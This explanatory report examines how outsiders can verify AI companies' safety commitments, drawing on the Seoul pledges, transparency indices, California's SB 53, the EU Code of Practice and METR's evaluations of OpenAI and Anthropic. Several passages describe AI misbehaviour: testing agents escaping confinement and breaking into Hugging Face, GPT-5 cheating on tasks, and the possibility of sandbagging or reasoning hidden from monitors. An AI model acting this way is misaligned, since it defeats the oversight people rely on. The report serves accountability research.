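Secure hardware can sign a statement of which software a server is running, but it can't show that a company tested a model for dangerous abilities or held it back because of the results. To check a safety process, outsiders have to start with whether the company has published the documents it promised. In May 2024, at a summit that the British and South Korean governments held in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by a set deadline.

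### What the companies agreed to

The sixteen were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them, and to describe what they would do if a model reached one. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring its risks below the thresholds.

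The text also gives the companies leeway. A company may withhold details of how it carries out the commitments if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The company itself decides what is disproportionate. Companies may also change their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", if they tell the public and give reasons. Paragraph IV contains the pledge not to deploy a dangerous model, so on a literal reading, a signatory could drop even that pledge without breaking the agreement, as long as it publicly explained why.

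### Who has published a framework

Four more companies signed later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Those twelve were ten of the original sixteen and two of the later four.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks before the summit, in September 2023, December 2023 and May 2024. Naver and Magic followed in the summer of 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 all published in early February 2025, as the deadline arrived, which suggests the deadline had some effect. Nvidia was late, since a March 2025 copy of METR's list still shows it without a framework. METR's March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* already counted twelve companies, so the total did not grow over the following nine months.

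Six of the other eight signatories had published nothing that METR would count. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names them as 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two, IBM and Samsung, are borderline. IBM summarised its existing governance practices but published no framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight companies broke the promise, a total that must include IBM and Samsung. None of the three Chinese signatories had kept the promise.

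Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline.

xAI met the Paris deadline only with a draft. The draft, of February 2025, covered future models that were not yet in development, and xAI promised a revised version within three months, which meant by 10 May. It published nothing by then. The final framework is dated 20 August, 102 days late by xAI's own schedule. In the meantime, on 9 July, the company had released Grok 4, so it launched its most capable model without a finished framework that applied to it.

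### System cards that came late or not at all

The Seoul text doesn't mention system cards by name. The signatories agreed to report their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, but the text sets no deadline for reporting on each model. Companies had usually published a card at launch, and in 2025 outsiders noticed three prominent exceptions.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card on 16 April, 22 days later. In the meantime, a Google executive told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental and had already tested the model for safety. But the public could use the model throughout that time. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

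OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to programmers on 14 April 2025 and said there would be no system card, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". When it added the model to ChatGPT a month later, it published some safety test scores on a separate web page.

xAI published Grok 4's model card 42 days after releasing the model, on the same day as its final framework. It doesn't appear to have given a reason for the delay. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, had written on X that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but at that point nobody outside the company could see the results.

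OpenAI's explanation is the most useful of these to someone checking promises, because it depends on a definition. The Seoul commitments apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". OpenAI had stronger models than GPT-4.1, so its claim was reasonable, but the company was deciding for itself whether the promise applied. The commitments companies made to the White House in July 2023 were narrower still, covering only models more powerful overall than anything already released. A company slightly behind its rivals could therefore have released a model without having to issue a report.

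In version 2 of its framework, Meta promised to publish a description of how it intends each frontier model to behave, including how honest it should be and whether it should accept being shut down. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found no such description for Muse Spark, Meta's newest model in the index. The wording the institute quotes has no deadline, so Meta had not yet broken the promise, and it is hard to say when a delay would break it.

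### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Since 2023, Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

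Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful company might make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic had hoped its example would lead other companies and governments to adopt similar limits, but this had happened less than it expected.

If Anthropic would have abandoned the pledge under pressure anyway, outsiders are better off knowing in advance. But if other companies adopt the new condition too, the pledge would bind at most one of them at a time, because only one company can have a significant lead. In a close race no company has one, so the pledge would bind none of them when they are most tempted to cut corners. Stelling and colleagues had raised a similar worry two months earlier, noting that several companies measure risk relative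 to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. OpenAI, for example, had reserved the right in April 2025 to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

The condition is also harder for outsiders to check. They would need to know what Anthropic's model could do and which safeguards were in place, as they would have under the old policy, but also how far ahead Anthropic was, which depends on rivals' unreleased models.

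Critics on the Future of Life Institute's grading panel described such changes as a "moving goalpost". The web page of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) quotes one of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, on the industry as a whole. He said that companies had promised to release new systems only with adequate safety measures and were now planning to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

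When Anthropic changed its approach, though, it published the new text and gave reasons, as it should under the Seoul commitments. It also numbers its versions. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, and five of them date from February 2026 or later. Anyone can compare the texts and see what Anthropic removed. That isn't possible with every framework. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that without a log of changes outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

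### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Few people have time to read twelve frameworks and every revision, so several groups of researchers condense companies' disclosures into scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that products like chatbots run on. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour, computing power and water; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and the tests the company ran; and 36 cover how people use the model and what the company does about misuse. One of those 36 is whether the company discloses its system prompt.

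The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (40.69, to be exact). It would be easy to conclude that companies had become much more secretive, but the researchers had also changed the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that they added new indicators and raised the bar for several old ones. They also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without these four, the 2025 average is

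$$\frac{13\times 40.69-(32+26+14+14)}{9}\approx 49.$$

About half of the fall disappears when the newcomers are left out. This comparison is still rough, because five of the companies in the 2024 index were not in the 2025 one. Some of the remaining fall comes from the harder criteria, and some comes from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

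IBM came first with 95, the highest score in the index's three years. Yet IBM signed the Seoul commitments and, by METR's account, never published a framework for severe risks. xAI, which tied for last place with 14, has published one. Only a few of the index's 100 indicators concern what a safety framework should contain, so a reader who took it as a ranking of safety would misjudge both companies.

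Scores also depend on who writes a company's transparency report. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta wrote their own (Stanford CRFM, 2025). The index team wrote the reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, searching public sources by hand and with an AI agent. A company that writes its own report can answer questions it had never addressed in public, whereas the team can only report what it finds. Wan and colleagues found that companies which prepared their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher, probably both because open companies are more willing to take part and because taking part raises their scores. In 2024, 74% of the companies that the team contacted agreed to submit a report. In 2025 only 30% did, and Anthropic was among those that had stopped.

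The index is more informative about particular gaps than about overall rank. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models. Without that information, a reader of a system card can't tell whether a good test result shows ability or memorization. Companies also often gave too little detail for others to repeat their tests.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

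The Future of Life Institute's index is broader and depends more on judgement. For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. They used published documents, research papers, test results and press reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

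Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Besides Russell, they were the machine learning researchers David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sharon Li; Robert Trager, who works on international governance; Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Each graded only the domains in their own field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

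| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Framework promised at Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ | Published |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | Published |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | Published |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D | Not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | Did not sign |
| xAI | F | D | D | Published |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | Did not sign |
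| Mistral | F | F | D- | Not published |

The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed or work out why a company got its grade. This matters most for companies with similar scores. Z.ai's D- is an average of 0.88 on a scale that runs to 4.3, and xAI's F is an average of 0.65, so a different choice of experts might well have reversed their order. The institute also notes that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies.

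The panel's outlook is another reason for caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models, because those companies' customers choose the safety controls. This may explain some of Mistral's low grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised.

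According to the report, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made pausing conditional on what competitors did. This finding depends less on the panel's outlook, because anyone can test it by comparing old and new versions of the four frameworks. The experts' further claim that the changes have "undermined safety frameworks across the board" is a judgement about the effects and is much harder to test.

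### Scores for the frameworks and for older promises

Stelling and colleagues graded the text of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. At least one AI company already meets each part of that 54%, so the low scores are hard to attribute to impossible standards from other industries.

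The marks agree fairly well with the institute's grades for safety frameworks, and Anthropic ranks first in both. But this agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and her colleagues did the work, also supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for that domain of the institute's index. The experts graded independently, but largely from the same material.

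The White House commitments of 2023 are an earlier test of whether companies keep voluntary promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the eight commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024.

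Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. The average score was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public document. A company with excellent security might publish nothing about it to avoid helping thieves, and the researchers acknowledge that such a company could have kept its commitment in private.

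### Why a high score is weak evidence of practice

All of these scores rely mostly on what companies disclose, so a company that follows its framework and one that ignores it can score the same. A high score may still be some evidence of good practice, because a company that takes safety seriously will probably find it easier to describe what it does. But once customers and regulators look at the scores, companies have a reason to improve their documents first, which is much easier than changing how they make release decisions.

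The institute's assessment of the Seoul commitments relies in part on companies' own statements. Its evidence sheet describes Anthropic's framework as "published & substantially implemented", meaning that most of the policies and safeguards in it are in operation, based on Anthropic's answer to the survey. That answer may be accurate, but nobody at the institute checked it, and the institute states in its report that its staff had to assume companies' official statements were true.

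The institute's staff seemingly didn't check some claims that they could have checked. The same edition again credits xAI with "regularly" releasing its Grok prompts, although the repository had by then gone more than six months without an update. It also dates the last update to December 2025 instead of November.

An unfavourable answer is more credible, because a company has little reason to invent one. When the institute asked specifically about OpenAI's policy on reporting serious incidents to governments, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. That reply is better evidence about OpenAI's process than most of the grades.

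## Legal duties to publish and obey a framework: California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks a poor grade and bad press. Since 1 January 2026, California has also been able to sue a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework. The state's law, SB 53, lets companies decide most of what their frameworks contain but requires them to follow what they adopt. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agreed to give regulators their system prompts, which SB 53 does not mention.

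### What SB 53 requires

The law covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations or have begun to. That total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of the law's duties fall on large developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Calling a model "not a frontier model", as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, doesn't by itself exempt a company. But outsiders can usually only estimate how much computing power went into a model. California's legislators seem to have recognized this problem, because they told a state department to consider each year whether anyone besides the developer can verify who is covered.

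A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the protections it applies, the security of its model weights and the risks of using models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't set the thresholds or how strong the protections must be. The framework must also cover the use of outside assessors, but SB 53 doesn't require a company to hire any, whereas Illinois has made independent audits mandatory.

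If a company makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This improves on the unexplained revisions that Stelling and colleagues found, but outsiders could still be reading a version that the company stopped following up to a month earlier.

Developers must also publish a transparency report no later than the day they release a new frontier model, and a system card can serve as the report. Large developers have to summarise in it their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A large developer that published its card weeks after releasing a new frontier model, as Google and xAI did in 2025, would now break the law unless it had already published the required information elsewhere. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify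 each redaction as far as they safely can. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published version.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The separate duty to comply with the framework has no such exception, so a company that sincerely misread its own framework could still be in breach.

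Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category.

### Incident reports that the public cannot read

Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to report it to an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also send reports to the Office, but they can't read the companies' reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office will publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and leaves out companies' names.

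The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be confined to a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury, but nobody appears to have been hurt. The part of the definition most likely to apply instead covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Whether the attack fits depends on what the agents did to OpenAI's own controls, so outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI had to report it.

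The attack also didn't trigger a public transparency report, because that duty begins when a company releases a model and OpenAI was still testing. For models used internally, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments, normally every three months, but those summaries are also confidential. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It wanted explicit duties to monitor models during training and evaluation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* (2026). Those duties would cover the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened, but monitoring by a company doesn't by itself give the public any information.

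New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53 but stricter in places. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and a repeat violation can cost up to $3 million. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. California has no equivalent body whose main job is to read the frameworks and ask questions about them.

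### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first well-known accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing it without safeguards its own framework required.

The clause at issue in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). These safeguards are meant to stop the model itself from misbehaving, for instance by acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

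OpenAI stated in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that this was the first model it was treating as High in cybersecurity, and that it had activated "the associated safeguards". It described these as layers of protection designed to impede "threat actors", people who might misuse the model. Protection against a model that deceives its developer is different. OpenAI stated that this second kind was necessary only if high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

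The dispute is therefore over whether the framework already contained the second condition. OpenAI told Nolan that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the statement in the card clarified the intended meaning. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. He thought OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

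OpenAI's reading makes some sense. A model that writes excellent attack code but loses track of its task after an hour is less likely to carry out a long deception than one that can work alone for days. But if OpenAI had always meant this, it could have amended the framework before the release and given its reasons, as SB 53 allows. Instead, OpenAI explained the condition on the day that the condition excused it from a duty, which makes the explanation harder to trust.

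Even if OpenAI is right about the clause, someone still has to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Outsiders could prove some parts of the complaint but not others:

| Question | What anyone could read | What only OpenAI had |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI treat the model as High in cybersecurity? | Its statement in the system card | Nothing further needed |
| Did the framework require the extra safeguards? | The framework's wording | Records of how staff understood it before the release |
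| Were those safeguards in place? | OpenAI's argument that they weren't required | Records of how it deployed and monitored the model |
| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | OpenAI's conclusion that it did not | Detailed test results and the views of its internal safety advisers |

OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests, which measure something related, and on the judgement of staff, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. That result is a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but the benchmarks don't define "long-range".

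OpenAI also treated the two uncertainties differently. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity but classed it as High because it couldn't rule this out. It also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, but there it took the absence of a positive result as a reason not to apply the safeguards. Its internal records may contain a good explanation for the difference.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. No official finding on the complaint appears to have been published by mid-November 2026. The lack of a finding isn't evidence that OpenAI complied, because the office could have dropped an investigation, or never opened one, without telling anyone.

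### A second complaint, about missing risk levels

In September the Midas Project made a further accusation that relies less on private facts. According to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026), it alleged that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments, including one for loss of control. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian account of the dispute, reports that in May OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework. Under it, OpenAI would assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would assign each risk a level from one to three, which would determine the safeguards.

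The Midas Project said these levels were missing from the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, which anyone can check by reading the cards. If OpenAI had assigned the levels, SB 53 seems to require a summary of the results, and if it hadn't, it seems not to have followed the framework. An outsider can therefore argue that OpenAI violated SB 53 without knowing whether it assigned the levels.

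OpenAI replied that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the basis of its approach, and it described the newer document as explaining how its practices fit regulatory requirements. On that view, the levels may not be a separate promise. However, the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, so tests under it can't simply replace the missing one. A court might have to decide which document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53. Companies could avoid this problem by labelling one document as binding.

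### What a subpoena revealed

After the Hugging Face attack, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and on 30 September served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. He said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) that the questions concerned cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models. He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

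OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Anyone relying on OpenAI's publications would have been unaware of roughly two-thirds of the incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may therefore have been minor.

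Even California seems to have had trouble getting more information from OpenAI. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his office's claim that the company had not answered detailed questions. OpenAI disputes this account. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with the office, published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

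The lawsuit could test OpenAI's claims about its safety process. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. If the case goes ahead, a judge can order OpenAI to hand over records showing what its staff monitored and when they knew about any escape. Journalists and watchdog groups have no comparable way to get those records.

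Bonta based the case on California's general law against unfair competition and its law on public nuisance, and the complaint's caption doesn't cite SB 53. The older laws let him ask the court to make OpenAI change its conduct and surrender profits, whereas SB 53 provides only for penalties. But the unfair competition law's penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum.

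Private groups can't sue for penalties under SB 53, so they too have used the Unfair Competition Law. In November four advocacy organisations, including Public Citizen, asked a court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. Much of its opening relies on the companies' own public warnings, which outsiders can get without a subpoena.

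### System prompts in the EU's Model Reports

The EU regulates the most capable general-purpose models through its AI Act. A company can show that it complies by voluntarily signing and following the Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* explains that independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the Code. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators will presume a company following the Code complies with the Act, which reduces the company's paperwork.

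Measure 7.1 of the Code requires a signatory's Model Report to describe how the signatory intends the model to behave, including the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt. The signatory sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

The public sees much less. Under another part of the Code, signatories publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary has to describe the risk assessment and safeguards at a high level, but a company can leave out the system prompt and still comply.

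The Code refers to "the system prompt" as if each model had only one. Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI argues in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) that signatories must supply the prompts for all their own products that use the model, such as the website, the phone apps and the API. His main reason is that prompts can differ in ways that matter for safety. For example, the published Grok 4 chat prompt told the model to take a non-partisan view of certain loaded political questions, but the API prompt did not. Chan's interpretation is persuasive, but it doesn't bind the AI Office.

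The Code defines a system prompt fairly broadly, as the instructions, guidelines and contextual information that a model receives before a user interaction begins. This would arguably include the tool descriptions that Anthropic leaves out of its public archive. It probably wouldn't include the reminders that Anthropic sends to Claude partway through a conversation. The AI Office could therefore receive a fuller prompt than the public can read without getting everything the model receives.

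Chan argues that the submitted prompts must match the ones in use, and suggests that the Office could check by asking the company whether they are current, comparing them with prompts that outsiders have extracted, or requesting documents about the controls that prevent unauthorised changes. The first method relies on the company's word and the second on extracted prompts of uncertain quality. The third would have been relevant to Grok in May 2025, when somebody bypassed xAI's review process, but documents describing a process don't show that staff followed it.

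By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Measure 7.1. Meta refused to sign but still has to comply with the AI Act. Chan notes that the Commission expects companies that haven't signed the Code to explain how their own measures meet the law, for example by comparing them with the Code's.

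xAI stopped updating its public prompt repository in November 2025, but as a signatory it has committed to giving the AI Office the prompt for each new model that the chapter covers. Mistral has not published the framework it promised at Seoul, but it would have to give the Office one if it has a model in the Code's most capable category. In both cases, European officials may hold documents that the public cannot see.

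Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the AI Act it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving false or incomplete information in answer to a formal request. It can also ask for access to source code when it evaluates a model. Officials who inspected the software that assembles a chatbot's input could directly compare the live prompt with the submitted one, which outsiders can't do.

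No published case appears to show the Commission using these powers to check a system prompt. It may have requested information privately, since it has no general duty to publish its requests or the replies. For now, outsiders can verify that the powers exist, but not whether they have made any company's submitted prompt more accurate.

### Promises that only staff can check

Outsiders cannot check some claims about a safety process from a model's answers or from the documents a company has to publish. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. To check this, an outsider would have needed to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured at the time and how much the team received, but OpenAI published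 neither figure.

The first evidence came from former insiders. When Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its allocation had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more. By then, OpenAI had disbanded the team.

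Those accounts are credible because several people with direct knowledge agreed, though readers couldn't see the allocation records. The promise was also vague, which made it harder to show that OpenAI had broken it. Ten months into a four-year period, OpenAI could still have planned to provide most of the computing power later. Disbanding the team made that defence much weaker but didn't show what the plan had been.

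Under SB 53, the Attorney General could sue a large developer for breaking a promise like this if the developer had put it in its framework. A promise in a blog post would be harder to enforce, because a company that made it in good faith could argue that its plans changed afterwards.

SB 53 protects employees who report what they know if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents and they reasonably believe that the company has broken this law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The company may not punish them or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have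 acted the same way without the report.

These protections cover reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues at the company. They don't cover telling a journalist, which is how the public learned about the missing computing power. The Attorney General will publish only an anonymised annual summary of employees' reports, starting in 2027, and the reports themselves are exempt from public records requests. A researcher who reported a broken promise through these channels might prompt an investigation, but the public might never learn which company broke it.

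## Evaluators given inside access: METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic

Employees and state investigators can see a company's private records, but the public may never learn what they find. A company can also invite an external evaluator to examine some of those records and publish conclusions. METR, the non-profit that compared companies' safety frameworks, has worked with developers in this way since 2023, when it tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. METR usually explains what a company showed it and under what conditions, so readers can judge the terms of a review as well as its findings.

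### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

METR evaluated GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. METR wanted to know whether this model, or a slightly better one, could speed up AI research enormously, sabotage the company that built it, or get computers and money and keep itself running without human help.

Its main measurement was the time horizon. METR gives a model software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve to the model's success rate. The curve can be written as

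$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is called the 50% time horizon. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. METR considered this far too short for the first and third of those dangers, and it thought modest further development was unlikely to change that.

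A low score is reassuring only if the model was trying to do well. A model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. METR could look for this itself because it had access to GPT-5's reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It used another AI system to search the traces and concluded that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging. The search also revealed many cases of cheating on the tasks.

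But the traces are only good evidence if training didn't teach the model to keep such thoughts out of them. If a company penalises a model every time it writes that it is about to cheat, the model may stop cheating, or it may just stop writing about it. METR couldn't tell from the traces which had happened, and only OpenAI knew how it had trained GPT-5. OpenAI might also have had a special tool or prompting method that made the model much more capable than it appeared in METR's tests.

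METR therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. The public can't read the whole exchange. Sato, who works at METR, said in an online discussion that METR had removed details and specific wording of the checklist from the published report, along with some longer extracts from the reasoning traces. He said the cuts did not affect the conclusions.

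METR was more open about the assurances for a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it evaluated in November 2025. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and that no direct training pressure had pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically and that it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results. METR summarised these statements in a table and added, "We have not independently verified these statements".

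METR could still test some of OpenAI's assurances indirectly. It ran the model with both OpenAI's Codex software and its own, and the model did worse with Codex, so METR had probably not missed an obvious way to improve the model's performance. METR also used a monitor to search a sample of reasoning traces for sandbagging. In an earlier trial, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. But finding no sandbagging can't confirm the assurance about training, because a model trained to hide its reasoning would produce clean traces too.

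### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

In October 2025 Anthropic published an argument about the risk its own models posed and invited METR to criticise it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They described the exercise as practice for obligations that might arise under Anthropic's safety framework.

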